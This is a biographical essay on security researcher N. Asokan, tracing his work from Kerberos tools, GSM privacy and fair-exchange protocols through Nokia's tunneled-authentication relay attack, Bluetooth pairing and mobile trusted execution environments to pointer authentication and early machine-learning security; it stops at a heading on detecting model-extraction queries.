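# N. Asokan: a career in systems security and machine learning security

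## Who is N. Asokan, and how did he come to security research?

N. Asokan is a computer scientist who works on systems security, the study of how to protect whole computing systems, including their hardware, software, protocols and users, against deliberate attack. He is a professor at the University of Waterloo in Canada, which named him a University Professor in April 2026, a title that its holders keep until they retire. Since January 2026 he has also held a five-year visiting Wallenberg Chair at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. He held a Cheriton Chair at Waterloo from September 2019 to December 2025 (University of Waterloo, 2026), though many profiles still list it as current.

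In his short biography, Asokan describes systems security as including hardware security features, cryptographic protocol design and the security of machine learning. He came to machine learning late, after seventeen years in industrial laboratories. His research team, the Secure Systems Group, aims to build systems that are secure, easy to use and inexpensive to deploy. His concern with deployment goes back to his doctoral work, which gained a large following among researchers but was hardly used in practice.

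The list below gives Asokan's degrees and posts, including a part-time professorship in 2006–2007 that he mentions on his website but not in the short biography.

- 1988: BTech (Hons.) in computer science and engineering, Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur
- 1989: MS in computer and information science, Syracuse University
- 1990–1995: software specialist at the University of Waterloo, and part-time doctoral student there
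- 1995–1999: IBM Zurich Research Laboratory, first as pre-doctoral fellow, then as research staff member
- 1998: PhD in computer science, University of Waterloo
- 1999–2012: Nokia Research Center, Helsinki
- March 2006–December 2007: part-time professor, Helsinki University of Technology (now part of Aalto University)
- 2012–2017: professor, University of Helsinki
- 2013–2019: professor, Aalto University (adjunct professor until August 2024)
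- Since September 2019: professor, University of Waterloo
- Since January 2026: visiting Wallenberg Chair, KTH

### Kerberos and the first tools

In *How I Met Security Research*, a blog post from November 2023, Asokan says he came to the field through a string of accidents. He had begun an engineering degree in Sri Lanka, but the civil war there drove him to start again from the first year in India. At Syracuse he became interested in parallel computers. He then needed a full-time job to support his family, and in 1990 he found one at the Math Faculty Computing Facility, which ran computers for Waterloo's mathematics faculty. University employees paid no tuition, so he enrolled as a part-time doctoral student. By the end of 1991 he had finished his coursework and comprehensive examination but still had no research topic. He tried a group working on network reliability and decided he lacked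 the mathematics for it.

In mid-1992 Asokan's manager, Bill Ince, walked into his office and asked him to set up Kerberos for the campus. Asokan did not know what Kerberos was. It is an authentication system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A user logs in once to a central server, which issues credentials that the user's programs can show to other machines instead of sending the password. Asokan read the source code and everything else he could find, and built the software for all the machine types that his unit supported, close to a dozen. Only a handful of people ever used it regularly. His doctoral thesis, *Fairness in Electronic Commerce* (Asokan, 1998), supports his later recollection of the episode by dating his interest in security to the day of Ince's request.

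The first tool Asokan wrote himself addressed a problem faced by a colleague, Ian! D. Allen, who had moved to Ottawa and had to administer Waterloo's graphics machines from there. To gain full control of a machine, Allen had to type a password into a program running on it, and the remote connection sent whatever he typed unencrypted. Whether that matters depends on the adversary model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, and what they know and can do. In the early 1990s, administrators worried about eavesdroppers on the network, who could read a password sent this way. They did not yet worry much about stronger attackers, who could take over a connection in progress.

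Asokan's solution was a pair of programs called the Kerberos Escort Service, or kesc. One ran on the remote machine, registered itself as a Kerberos service and started the program that needed the password. The other ran on Allen's side, used Kerberos to set up a temporary key with the first, read the password from him, encrypted it with that key and sent it. The remote program then decrypted the password and passed it to the program that needed it.

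Many machines did not run Kerberos, so he wrote a second tool, secure-comm, on the same pattern. It replaced Kerberos with a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which two machines send each other public values and each computes the same secret key, which an eavesdropper cannot compute from those values. His version was unauthenticated, meaning that neither machine checked whose value it had received. It therefore protected against eavesdroppers but not against a man-in-the-middle attack, in which an attacker secretly agrees on a separate key with each machine and can then read or alter messages before passing them on. SSL and ssh appeared a year or two later and became standard ways of protecting such connections. Asokan writes that he lacked the foresight to take his own tool in that direction. Both tools are now lost.

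### Hiding a phone's identity

By then he wanted to do research in security, but nobody in Waterloo's computer science department worked on it. He found a problem by reading the recently published specifications for GSM, the digital mobile phone standard. A phone must identify itself before a mobile network will serve it, which can let anyone listening track it. GSM's designers had seen this and gave each phone a temporary identifier, but Samfat, Molva and Asokan (1995), in *Untraceability in Mobile Networks*, described where this protection failed. A phone sent its permanent identifier unencrypted when its owner first switched it on, and again whenever the phone and network lost track of the temporary one. A fake base station could also request the permanent identifier, because phones of that generation could not check whether a base station was genuine.

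Asokan thought of the fix while driving his sister to a student work placement. It uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. The phone encrypts its identifier with its home network's public key, mixing in a fresh random number each time. The visited network cannot read the result and passes it on to the home network, which can. Without the random number, the same identifier would always encrypt to the same string, and an eavesdropper could track the phone by that string.

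Asokan thought the idea simple and rather obvious, and wrote it up as *Anonymity in a Mobile Computing Environment* for a new workshop on mobile computing, held in Santa Cruz in December 1994. Samfat and Molva (1994) proposed the same idea at the workshop in *A method providing identity privacy to mobile users during authentication*. Amir Herzberg, Hugo Krawczyk and Gene Tsudik offered a different method that needed no public-key operations. Asokan had no supervisor and no travel money, so he paid for his own flight and took notes at the workshop in exchange for free admission. A year later, a pseudonymous contributor to the Cypherpunks mailing list, Futplex (1995), referred readers to his paper.

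When Asokan joined Nokia in 1999, he suggested the scheme for the third-generation phone standards then being drafted. It wasn't adopted because engineers thought phones were too weak for public-key computation. The 5G standards now include a very similar scheme. Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Protecting Subscriber Identifiers with Subscription Concealed Identifier (SUCI)*, written for the US standards agency NIST, that a 5G phone can use its home operator's public key to conceal its permanent identifier, a feature available since 2019. Asokan does not claim credit for this. He writes that researchers proposed the idea again in the 2010s, apparently unaware of the papers from fifteen years earlier.

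The feature remains optional for operators, and it leaves one gap that the 1995 paper had described. Samfat and colleagues imagined an anonymous visitor to France whose phone must authenticate to a home network at the White House. If an observer knows that only the president and the vice president are travelling there, the name of the home network narrows the visitor's identity to those two people. 5G still sends the country and the home operator unencrypted because the visited network needs them for routing, and Bartock and colleagues warn that an adversary could use them to pick out an unusual subscriber in a crowd.

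### IBM Zurich

The workshop paper brought him to the attention of Herzberg and Tsudik, both at IBM. It also gave him the confidence to ask Jay Black, a professor and his manager's manager, to supervise him, although Black did not work on security. In 1995 Tsudik invited him to interview for a pre-doctoral position at IBM's research laboratory in Zurich. These positions paid 60 percent of a salary and left the remaining time for the thesis. Asokan could not support his family on that, so he assumed nothing would come of the interview and spent a relaxed day talking to the group. IBM offered him 80 percent. His department at Waterloo then refused to let him do his research abroad. It eventually agreed only because Johnny Wong, a member of his thesis committee, was about to spend a sabbatical at the same laboratory and promised to keep an eye on him.

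He arrived in November 1995. Within weeks Tsudik announced that he was leaving, and Asokan worked instead with Michael Waidner, who later became his formal co-supervisor alongside Black. Waidner was working on SEMPER (Secure Electronic Marketplace for Europe), a project that the European Commission had launched that year to design a general framework for trade over the internet. Its architects held that purchases, subscriptions, contracts and auctions all break down into sequences of exchanges. Asokan mainly worked on a common software layer that let an application use many different electronic payment systems. For his research, Waidner had him study these exchanges with Matthias Schunter, a fellow doctoral student, and the cryptographer Victor Shoup.

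### Optimistic fair exchange

Suppose Alice wants to buy an electronic airline ticket from Bob. Her payment and his ticket are both digital signatures, strings that only the signer can produce and anyone can check. If Alice pays first, Bob may keep the money and the ticket, and if Bob sends the ticket first, Alice may never pay. An exchange is fair when, at the end, either each side has what it expected or neither has gained anything.

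Before Asokan's thesis there were two main ways to arrange this. In the first, Alice and Bob both send their items to a third party they trust to act honestly, which checks the items and forwards them. This works for almost any kind of item, but the third party has to take part in every transaction and becomes a bottleneck. In the second, Alice and Bob take turns sending each other small pieces of their items. If one side stops early, each has to compute the missing remainder, so the method is fair only when both have similar computing power. That is unlikely when a customer deals with a large company, and the many rounds of messages are slow.

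The optimistic approach is based on the observation that most people behave correctly most of the time, so Alice and Bob deal directly and call on the third party only when something goes wrong. Waterloo's announcement credits Asokan with introducing these protocols, but in his thesis he calls the idea obvious and traces it to Holger Bürk and Andreas Pfitzmann in 1990. He claimed as his own the detailed protocols with proofs, and an analysis of how the nature of an item limits the fairness one can guarantee. Fairness is strong when the third party can produce or revoke the missing item. Otherwise, the injured side may end up with only an affidavit to take to court.

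Strong fairness in his main protocol depends on permits, which are guaranteed promises of an item. Bob can do nothing with Alice's permit by himself, but the third party can extract her payment from it. With permits, the exchange takes four steps.

1. Alice sends Bob a permit for her payment, with a description of the ticket she expects bound into it.
2. Bob checks it and sends Alice a permit for the ticket.
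3. Alice checks that and sends the payment.
4. Bob sends the ticket.

If Bob stops responding after the first step, Alice asks the third party to abort the exchange, and it will then refuse to open her permit. If Alice stops responding after the second step, Bob asks the third party to resolve the exchange and gives it the ticket and Alice's permit. The third party checks that the ticket fits her description, extracts her payment for him, and stores the ticket for her. If Alice has paid but receives no ticket, she also asks the third party to resolve the exchange, and it extracts the ticket from Bob's permit.

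Neither party can cheat by timing its requests, because the third party handles one request at a time and never both aborts and resolves the same exchange. If Bob secretly resolves and Alice, who has heard nothing, then tries to abort, she receives the stored ticket. Bob cannot abort in her name, because an abort request must contain a secret number that only she knows. The first version by Asokan and his colleagues, from 1996, relied on a deadline, which caused problems either way. A short deadline could expire before an honest party managed to complain, and a long one left the other party waiting without knowing the outcome. With abort and resolve, either party can force an end to the exchange whenever it likes, provided it can eventually reach the third party.

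### How a permit convinces without giving the item away

Bob must be sure that Alice's permit contains her payment, but opening it to check would already give him the payment. Verifiable encryption solves this problem. In *Technology Transfer from Security Research Projects*, a slide talk about his own projects, Asokan compares it to jewellery in a glass box, which you can see but not touch.

In many signature schemes, Alice can hand over her signature by handing over one secret number s. Bob knows a public value d = g^s, where g is a fixed number, but it is infeasible for him to compute s from d. Alice picks a random number s₀ and computes s₁ = s₀ − s. She encrypts s₀ and s₁ separately under the third party's public key and sends Bob both ciphertexts, along with v = g^(s₀). Bob tosses a coin to choose one ciphertext. Alice reveals the number inside and the randomness she used to encrypt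 it, so Bob can redo the encryption and check that it matches. He also checks that g^(s₀) = v if the number is s₀, or that d × g^(s₁) = v if it is s₁. The second equation should hold because g^s × g^(s₀ − s) = g^(s₀).

Bob keeps the unopened ciphertext as his permit. He now knows one of the two numbers, but that number alone does not help him find s. If he needs to resolve, the third party decrypts the other number, and subtracting s₁ from s₀ gives s.

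Alice could put rubbish in one of the ciphertexts and hope that Bob opens the good one, which happens half the time. So they repeat the procedure, known as cut-and-choose, with fresh random numbers. Bob needs only one sound round to recover s, so Alice must cheat in every round and guess every coin toss. Her chance of doing so over k rounds is 1 in 2^k. In *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, Asokan, Shoup and Waidner judged 40 rounds sufficient for most applications, which gives her a chance of about one in a trillion and requires roughly four kilobytes of data.

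Asokan and colleagues assumed a much stronger attacker than the one assumed for kesc. This attacker acts as one of the two parties, controls the whole network, and can delay the honest party's messages to the third party for any finite time. They proved the exchange fair under these conditions, given standard cryptographic assumptions and an honest third party. The scheme also worked with ordinary signature formats, so a bank or an airline would not have had to change its software, or even know that its customers were using the scheme.

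### A research success that nobody deployed

The thesis and the four papers drawn from it have more than 2,500 citations, by Waterloo's count. IBM Research implemented the protocols, and Schunter wrote his own dissertation on the subject, *Optimistic fair exchange* (2000). In *Analysis of a Fair Exchange Protocol*, Shmatikov and Mitchell used an automated checker to analyze a companion protocol for signing contracts. They found that a dishonest participant could produce inconsistent versions of the contract or replay old messages, and they showed how to repair the protocol.

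In the slide talk, Asokan says that the research impact did not carry over. Whoever runs the third party wants to earn money on every transaction, but the protocol's chief merit was that the third party would be involved in almost none of them. He illustrates the point with a variant from his thesis, in which Alice avoids the computation of cut-and-choose by obtaining certified encryptions of random numbers, or "coupons", from the third party in advance and using one in each exchange. In the talk, these are prepaid coupons that customers buy for every transaction, including those that go smoothly.

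Two decades later, he notes, online trade relies on reputation systems and on escrow services such as eBay's, where the third party mediates the deal as it did before the optimistic protocols. He concludes, among other things, that each additional independent party a scheme needs makes deployment less likely, and that "good enough beats perfect". He answers his own question about SEMPER's biggest impact with a link to log4j, a general-purpose logging library for Java.

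## What did he design at Nokia, and what became of it?

Asokan worked at Nokia Research Center in Helsinki from 1999 to 2012. He helped design a method for pairing Bluetooth devices that is now in billions of devices. He also helped design a way to log in to other services through the phone network, which became a standard that few services used, and a platform that let app developers use the security hardware inside phones, which Nokia shipped in its phones but didn't publicize.

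### Logging in through the phone network

Public-key certificates can prove who someone is online, but somebody has to check each person's identity and issue the certificate. Asokan did not expect a worldwide system for this to appear. Mobile operators had already solved a similar problem for phone calls. Each subscriber has a smart card, the SIM, containing a secret key that the operator also holds. Some businesses were already finding their own uses for the phone network. Asokan mentions one in his slide talk on technology transfer, a Coke vending machine that took payment by text message in 1997. He and his colleagues wanted to turn phone authentication into a service that any application could use.

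Third-generation phone networks authenticate a subscriber as follows.

1. The phone sends its permanent identifier to the network it is visiting, which passes it to the home operator.
2. The home operator picks a random challenge. From the challenge and the subscriber's secret key, it computes the correct response, a code showing that the challenge is genuine, and two session keys. It sends all of these to the visited network.
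3. The visited network forwards the challenge and the code to the phone.
4. The SIM computes the same values from its own copy of the key. If the code is right and the challenge is not an old one, the phone sends its response.
5. The visited network compares this with the correct response. If they match, the phone and the network now share the session keys.

The Generic Authentication Architecture (GAA) reuses this exchange. The phone runs it with a "bootstrapping server", and other servers can then obtain keys from that server to protect their communication with the phone. One such server could issue the phone a short-lived certificate. Asokan says he jointly conceived the project that led to GAA, and he later wrote a book about GAA with four co-authors.

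3GPP, the body that sets mobile phone standards, adopted GAA. Companies implemented it for a few services, such as mobile television, but none of those services became popular. Asokan notes that people now use their Google or Facebook accounts to log in to other services. Variants of the idea did better, including EAP-SIM, which authenticates a device with the credentials on its SIM.

### A relay attack on the team's own design

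The first version of the team's protocol for issuing certificates had a flaw. It began with a TLS tunnel, the kind of encrypted connection that protects websites. The server proves its identity when the tunnel opens, but the client usually does not. The phone was to open a tunnel to the certificate server, run the phone authentication inside it, and then request a certificate through the same tunnel. An attacker could obtain a certificate in a subscriber's name like this:

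1. The attacker opens a tunnel to the certificate server, which accepts it because clients need not identify themselves at this stage.
2. The attacker poses as a mobile network and asks the victim's phone for its identifier, then sends the identifier through the tunnel.
3. The server obtains a challenge from the victim's home operator and sends it back through the tunnel. The attacker forwards it to the phone.
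4. The phone finds that the challenge is genuine and responds.
5. The attacker sends the response through the tunnel. The server finds it correct and issues a certificate to whoever is at the other end, which is the attacker.

TLS and the phone authentication both work as designed here. The phone correctly verifies that the home operator created the challenge, but not who delivered it or where the response will go.

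Asokan and his Nokia colleagues Valtteri Niemi and Kaisa Nyberg found the flaw in September 2002. Asokan calls it "rather obvious" in *Man-in-the-middle attacks in tunneled authentication protocols*. They then saw the same mistake in several protocols under discussion at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. They named PIC, PEAP and EAP-TTLS as examples in *Man-in-the-Middle in Tunnelled Authentication Protocols* (2002). PEAP was proposed to protect logins to networks, including wireless ones. An attacker could use the same relay to get onto a wireless network as somebody else.

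Asokan, Nyberg and Niemi (2003) gave three conditions for the attack in their slides *Man-in-the-middle in Tunnelled Authentication*. The phone must use the same credential inside and outside the tunnel, the tunnel must not identify the client, and the keys from the phone authentication must go unused afterwards. Operators could remove the first condition by issuing a second SIM for use inside tunnels, but the design was meant to reuse the SIMs people already had. Identifying the client when the tunnel opens would remove the second, but it would also make the authentication inside the tunnel unnecessary.

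The team therefore proposed using the keys from the phone authentication to tie the two protocols together cryptographically, a technique called channel binding. The two ends either compute the final session key from both these keys and the tunnel's secret, or compute a check value from both and compare it. In a relay attack, the attacker knows the tunnel's secret but not the phone authentication keys, so the attacker cannot produce the right result. The SIM and the phone authentication need no changes, but the inner protocol must produce a suitable key, and many simple password logins do not.

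### The Cambridge workshop and RFC 6813

Asokan presented the work at a security protocols workshop in Cambridge in April 2003. Christianson, Crispo and colleagues (2005) published the paper in *Security Protocols* with a transcript of the discussion. John Ioannidis interrupted near the start to be, in his words, "even more offensive than usual". He accused Asokan of using industry's worst protocols to justify what he was doing. Asokan replied that he was not justifying them, but that companies had issued credentials at great expense and were going to reuse them.

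Matt Blaze asked how expensive new SIMs could be when people bought a new phone every two years. Asokan answered that operators no longer wanted to pay for them. Ross Anderson pointed out that hardly any third-generation phones had been sold, so there was little old equipment to accommodate. Jari Arkko accepted that the attack was real but doubted that anyone needed a tunnel around an authentication method that was already strong. Asokan said one reason to use a tunnel was privacy, since it hides the user's identity from eavesdroppers.

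The people in the room argued over whether researchers should repair the flawed combinations or tell engineers to start again, though nobody defended the combinations themselves. Ioannidis thought a proper new design would probably be easier than a repair. Michael Roe countered that writing a protocol takes little effort compared with testing it and getting different manufacturers' products to work together, which can take years. Blaze observed that combining two protocols means designing a new one, though engineers often don't treat it that way. Blaze's point supports Asokan's case for analyzing the combinations, whichever side was right about repairs.

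Asokan and his co-authors had contacted several designers in October 2002, and by the time the paper was published, new drafts of PEAP and of IKEv2, a protocol for setting up secure internet connections, included binding. Other designers withdrew their proposals. But *An inconvenient truth about tunneled authentications* (2010) showed that most tunneled logins, including those using PEAP, were still open to man-in-the-middle attacks despite binding and other countermeasures.

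The attack is now named after Asokan in an IETF document, RFC 6813, *The Network Endpoint Assessment (NEA) Asokan Attack Analysis*. In it, Salowey and Hanna (2012) describe a version that Pasi Eronen had worked out for systems that check a computer's condition before letting it onto a network. An infected computer passes off a clean computer's report as its own. Salowey and Hanna recommend binding the report to the tunnel that carries it. RFC 6813 is an informational document and is not on the standards track, though people often call it a standard, including Asokan himself.

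### Pairing Bluetooth devices by comparing numbers

Around 2005, people paired Bluetooth devices by typing the same PIN into both. An eavesdropper who recorded the exchange could try every four-digit PIN and find the right one within seconds. Longer codes were safer but annoyed users. Some car kits took session keys from the phone's SIM and therefore required a 16-character passcode, and manufacturers had to pay for the resulting customer support calls.

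The Diffie-Hellman exchange that Asokan had used in secure-comm needs no PIN to keep out eavesdroppers, but it doesn't stop a man in the middle. One solution is to let the user check that the devices have received the right keys. Suppose a phone and a laptop exchange public keys, and each hashes the two keys, scrambling them into an unpredictable four-digit number. If both screens show the same number, the user approves the connection.

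This simple version fails because an attacker between the two devices can send the laptop their own key in place of the phone's. That fixes the number on the laptop's screen, say 4071. The attacker then tries keys until they find one that would make the phone show 4071 too, and sends it to the phone. Asokan says this takes at most 10,000 guesses, though that is actually the average for a random search. A PC of the time could make 100,000 guesses a second, so the attack would take about a tenth of a second. Two more digits would extend it only to ten seconds.

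The solution is to make the attacker choose before seeing the result. *Initializing Security Associations for Personal Devices* (Asokan, 2007) sets out the steps that follow the key exchange.

1. The phone picks a long random value and sends the laptop a hash of it. This is a commitment: it hides the value, but the phone cannot change the value later without the laptop noticing.
2. The laptop sends back a random value of its own.
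3. The phone reveals its value, and the laptop checks it against the hash.
4. Each device computes the four-digit number from both keys and both random values, and the user compares the screens.

The attacker has to run this exchange separately with each device. The attacker must send the phone a random value before the phone reveals its own, and must commit to a value with the laptop before the laptop sends one. The attacker can't calculate the numbers until it is too late to change anything that goes into them. The numbers match by luck once in 10,000 attempts, and faster computers don't improve those odds. A failed attempt also leaves mismatched numbers on the screens.

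Asokan designed this version with Sven Laur and Kaisa Nyberg, and other researchers worked on the same problem. Asokan traces the comparison of short strings to Phil Zimmermann's PGPfone, a program for encrypted calls, in 1996. According to Laur and Pasini (2009), Serge Vaudenay's 2005 protocol was the first to reach the best possible security for a string of a given length.

The Bluetooth standard adopted the design in July 2007 as part of Secure Simple Pairing, which devices have used from version 2.1 onwards. In Bluetooth, the design shows six digits, which cuts the attacker's chance to about one in a million. Secure Simple Pairing also has other modes, because many devices cannot display a number. If one device has only a keypad, the user types a six-digit code that the other displays, and the devices check it one bit at a time over 20 rounds. Two devices can also exchange the security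 information over a very short-range radio link when touched together.

Headsets usually pair in "Just Works" mode, in which the devices run the same exchange but show no numbers. This protects against eavesdroppers, but nobody can notice an attacker in the middle. Nitesh Saxena, Jan-Erik Ekberg, Kari Kostiainen and Asokan had proposed a remedy in 2006 for devices with a single light. The light blinks out the check value, and a phone's camera reads it.

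### Opening secure hardware to app developers

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that runs code and stores secrets in isolation from the rest of the device. On most phones it is a separate mode of the main processor. The phone starts in this secure mode, sets up the TEE, and then switches to normal mode to run the operating system and apps. Some of the chip's memory is accessible only in secure mode, so even an attacker who controls the operating system cannot directly read a key stored there.

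Phones had TEEs long before most people wanted to keep anything valuable on them. Regulators wanted manufacturers to protect the settings of a phone's radio, and operators wanted to stop customers from unlocking phones sold at a discount. In *Designing Trust*, Matala, Nyman and Asokan (2019) drew on 15 interviews with researchers, developers and managers to trace how Nokia came to deploy the first widely used mobile TEE in the early 2000s. Nokia worked with the chip companies Texas Instruments and ARM, and chose a secure mode because it cost less than a separate chip. Matala and colleagues found that engineers had driven the project, rather than a strategic decision by senior management.

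App developers got little benefit from this hardware. In *The Untapped Potential of Trusted Execution Environments on Mobile Devices*, Ekberg, Kostiainen and Asokan explain that manufacturers used it mainly for their own purposes. Some phones let apps store keys in hardware and use them for standard operations such as encryption and signing. But developers could not install new programs in the TEE, so a bank with its own method for generating one-time codes still had to give customers a separate device.

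Asokan initiated and led On-board Credentials, a Nokia project that ran from 2005 to 2013. He worked with Ekberg, Kostiainen and others to put a small interpreter inside the TEE. Developers wrote short programs for it in BASIC or a lower-level language. Secure memory was so scarce that the interpreter often had to pause, encrypt its working data, and leave it in ordinary memory until the program resumed. The interpreter ran one program at a time and encrypted each program's saved data with a key that depended on the program's code, so a different program or an altered copy could not open the data.

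A service also needed a way to send its secrets to a phone without asking Nokia for permission. *On-board Credentials* (Asokan, 2012) describes how a "family key" lets a railway company, for example, do this.

1. The phone sends the railway a public key with a certificate signed by the manufacturer. The certificate shows that the matching private key is inside a genuine TEE.
2. The railway picks a random family key, encrypts it with the phone's public key, and sends it. Only the TEE can decrypt it.
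3. The railway encrypts its ticketing secrets with the family key and sends those.
4. The railway sends a hash of each program that may use the secrets, protected with the same family key. The TEE gives the secrets only to programs whose hashes match.

Any service could create a family if the phone's user agreed, and could later approve a new version of its program without replacing the secrets. A service that knew one family's key could not use it to access another family's secrets.

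According to the Secure Systems Group's project page, *On-board Credentials*, Nokia put the system on all its Symbian Belle and Windows Phone 8 devices. The Windows Phone 8 devices included Lumia phones, on which Asokan says it was deployed "silently". One use was MirrorLink, a system for showing a phone's apps on a car's dashboard. The car has to check that the phone will follow rules on driver distraction, so the TEE provides attestation, signed evidence of what software the phone is running.

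Nokia also tested the system for tickets on New York's Long Island Rail Road, in a trial with more than 100 users. The railway had no ticket gates, so passengers tapped their phones themselves and only sometimes met an inspector. A dishonest passenger could stop the phone from reporting any trip on which no inspector had appeared. Ekberg and colleagues therefore added a counter to the ticketing program in the TEE. Each signature included the counter's value, so the railway could spot a missing report. It could also limit how far the counter might advance. On-board Credentials let the team add the counter to phones that people already owned, which a standard set of encryption functions would not have allowed.

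Few other services followed. Asokan says the obstacles included the question "who takes liability?" and the need to avoid encroaching on other companies' business. In a traditional smart card system, a central authority decides what goes on the card and is an obvious party to hold responsible if something goes wrong. On-board Credentials had no such authority, and its designers still listed liability as an unsolved limitation in 2012. They also conceded that a phone's TEE resisted physical tampering less than the best smart cards did. Later industry standards gave apps more access to TEEs, but Asokan describes the freedom to install one's own programs there as still "elusive".

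### How much did this work matter?

The University of Waterloo describes these years more favorably than Asokan does. Its 2026 announcement of his University Professorship credits him with pioneering mobile TEEs with his Nokia colleagues. In an interview for Waterloo's *Professor N. Asokan joins Cheriton School of Computer Science* (2019), Asokan said his colleagues were designing the hardware when he became interested in the subject. His own project opened up that hardware to others. Waterloo correctly describes GAA as part of a worldwide phone standard but omits that the services built on it failed to catch on.

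The accounts also differ on the relay attack. Waterloo says it strongly influenced research and practice. In the 2019 interview, Asokan called it his most significant accomplishment because of its effect on industry, but said it was "not a significant scientific contribution". He also said the discovery came about "because we made a mistake".

The two largely agree on Bluetooth, his clearest practical success. Waterloo's statement that every Bluetooth device uses the pairing protocols still needs some qualification, because "Just Works" pairing omits the comparison of numbers that stops a man-in-the-middle attack.

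In his slide talk, Asokan argues that research interest in a design does not imply use in products, or vice versa. Optimistic fair exchange attracted many papers but almost no users. Nokia shipped On-board Credentials in several phone models, but the team struggled to publish papers about it. Asokan thinks it was somewhat ahead of its time, and says that papers on TEEs are now common.

One reason he gives is that researchers and companies want different things from a design. He advises researchers to ask the people who would use or pay for it what they need, and to start with a problem that is already causing them trouble. Bluetooth pairing fits this advice because manufacturers were paying for the support calls. He also thinks negative results deserve more credit, since engineers can use a warning about a common mistake even when the underlying idea is simple.

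Asokan credits standardization with bringing the pairing protocol and channel binding into wide use, but says its politics can suffocate a good idea, and gives GAA as an example. He draws these lessons from five of his own projects, judged in hindsight, so they are weak evidence about what succeeds in general. But the contrast between GAA and Bluetooth pairing fits the lesson he drew from fair exchange, that each additional independent party makes deployment less likely. A GAA login needed an operator, a phone maker and an outside service to take part, while a manufacturer could build the new pairing method into its own phones and headsets.

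## How did a systems security researcher come to work on machine learning?

Asokan left Nokia for the University of Helsinki in 2012 and added a post at Aalto University in 2013. His group there first used machine learning as a tool, for example to recognize insecure household devices. From about 2017, it also studied how to protect machine learning models and the people who use them. He also continued his earlier work on securing phones and processors.

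### The group and its funding

The Helsinki group took on its first recruit in March 2013 and had two postdoctoral researchers and five master's students a year later (Asokan, 2014, *Secure Systems Group*). They worked mainly on mobile security. In one project, they studied whether the list of apps on a phone could reveal that the phone was prone to malware.

By December 2018 Asokan was leading the Secure Systems Group at Aalto with Tuomas Aura. He had also established the Helsinki-Aalto Center for Information Security (HAIC), which the two universities ran jointly to attract and train students. It offered them financial aid using donations from F-Secure, Intel, Nixu, Huawei and Aalto.

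Intel also funded Asokan's research through two institutes, one for secure computing (2014–2017) and one for autonomous and resilient systems (2017–2020), according to his slides *Systems Security Research and Education at Aalto*. All results went into the public domain. The second institute helped fund the group's early papers on stealing machine learning models.

### Signing pointers

In his 2019 interview with the University of Waterloo, Asokan still called platform security his main interest. His example was a new feature of ARM processors, the kind found in most phones.

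A pointer is a number that a program uses to find a piece of data or its next instruction in memory. In programs written in C or C++, a bug can let an attacker overwrite pointers while the program runs. One target is the return address, where the processor continues when a function finishes. By changing return addresses, an attacker can chain together fragments of the program's code to make it do something else, without adding new code.

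ARM's pointer authentication lets the processor detect such changes. The processor fills the spare bits of a 64-bit pointer, 24 in a standard Linux setup, with a short code. It computes the code from the address, a secret key that the program cannot read, and a "modifier" that describes where the program may use the pointer. Before using the pointer, the program has the processor check the code. If the check fails, the processor makes the pointer unusable.

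An attacker who cannot forge a signed pointer may still copy one and substitute it for another with the same modifier. Liljestrand, Chinea Perez and colleagues, including Asokan, analyzed these reuse attacks in *PAC it up* (2018). Compilers already signed return addresses, using the program's current position on its stack as the modifier, but different function calls can share that position. The team built a compiler extension that also ties pointers to the type of thing they point to, so that an attacker cannot swap in a pointer of another type. It was the first to use ARM's pointer-signing feature to protect pointers to data as well as code. Protecting return addresses and code pointers slowed programs by less than 0.5 percent on average. Protecting data pointers slowed them by 19.5 percent on a standard benchmark, a substantial slowdown for a group that wanted security to be inexpensive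 to deploy.

Linux and Windows on ARM now use pointer authentication to protect their kernels, according to *LIPPEN* (2026). Their use of ARM's feature does not mean that they adopted the team's extension. Attackers have also found a way around the check. Processors run some instructions before knowing whether they are needed, and an attacker can use this to test a forged authentication code without crashing the program. ARM has since changed the design to hide the outcome of such tests.

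### Recognizing devices by their traffic

Many internet-connected household devices have security flaws that their makers are slow to fix. In *IoT Sentinel*, Miettinen, Sadeghi and colleagues (2016) proposed letting people keep such devices while limiting what the devices can connect to. The home router first has to identify each device's model and software version, and the team used machine learning for this.

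When a new device joins a network, it goes through a setup routine, and the router records the packets it sends. The router extracts 23 features from each packet, such as the protocols it uses, its size, and how many destinations the device has contacted so far. None of these features depends on the packet's contents, so the method also works on encrypted traffic. The features of the first 12 distinct packets form a fingerprint of 276 numbers.

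The router sends the fingerprint to an outside service, which has a separate classifier for each device type it knows. Each classifier answers yes or no. If several answer yes, the service compares the whole packet sequence with five stored examples of each candidate and picks the closest. It then decides how much access the device should have:

- **Trusted:** a known type with no reported flaws can use the internet freely and connect to other trusted devices.
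- **Restricted:** a type with known flaws can reach only a few internet addresses, such as its maker's cloud service, and other untrusted devices.
- **Strict:** an unknown type gets no internet access and can connect only to other untrusted devices.

Miettinen and colleagues tested their identification system on 27 types of device sold in Europe in early 2016, including cameras, smart plugs, scales and a kettle. They set up each device 20 times, with a factory reset in between. They repeatedly trained the classifiers on nine tenths of the fingerprints and tested them on the rest. The system identified the right type 81.5 percent of the time, compared with 3.7 percent for random guessing. It was over 95 percent accurate for 17 types, but about 50 percent for the other ten.

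The system confused those ten with similar products from the same maker. The team argued that this hardly matters, because devices with the same hardware and software probably have the same flaws. That is convincing for three D-Link alarms and sensors and two TP-Link plugs, which the team knew had the same hardware and software. It is less certain for the other five, which included a coffee machine that the system confused with the kettle. But when those two received a software update, their fingerprints changed, so the system might be able to tell a repaired device from a vulnerable one.

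The 81.5 percent figure does not cover unfamiliar devices, because every type in the test also appeared in the training data. The team also did not evaluate the step of looking up a device's flaws.

### From tool to target

IoT Sentinel uses classifiers to protect a network when attackers target its devices. Asokan's group was also starting to ask what an attacker could do to a machine learning system itself. In 2017 the group published MiniONN, a cryptographic method that lets a cloud service run a neural network on a customer's data without seeing the data.

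In the 2019 interview, Asokan said he turned to machine learning because people were building and deploying machine learning systems at an incredible pace, so the systems' security and privacy was "not only interesting but also likely to be very important".

One problem the group worked on was model extraction, which the hardware he had worked on at Nokia does not prevent. A company can keep its model on its own servers or inside a phone's TEE so that nobody can copy the file, but customers still need to send the model inputs and get answers. In model extraction, an attacker poses as a customer, collects many answers, and trains a new model on them. The attacker gets a similar model without paying to collect and label the data. They can also use the copy to find adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that a model misclassifies, and the original will also misclassify many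 of these.

### PRADA: looking for unnatural queries

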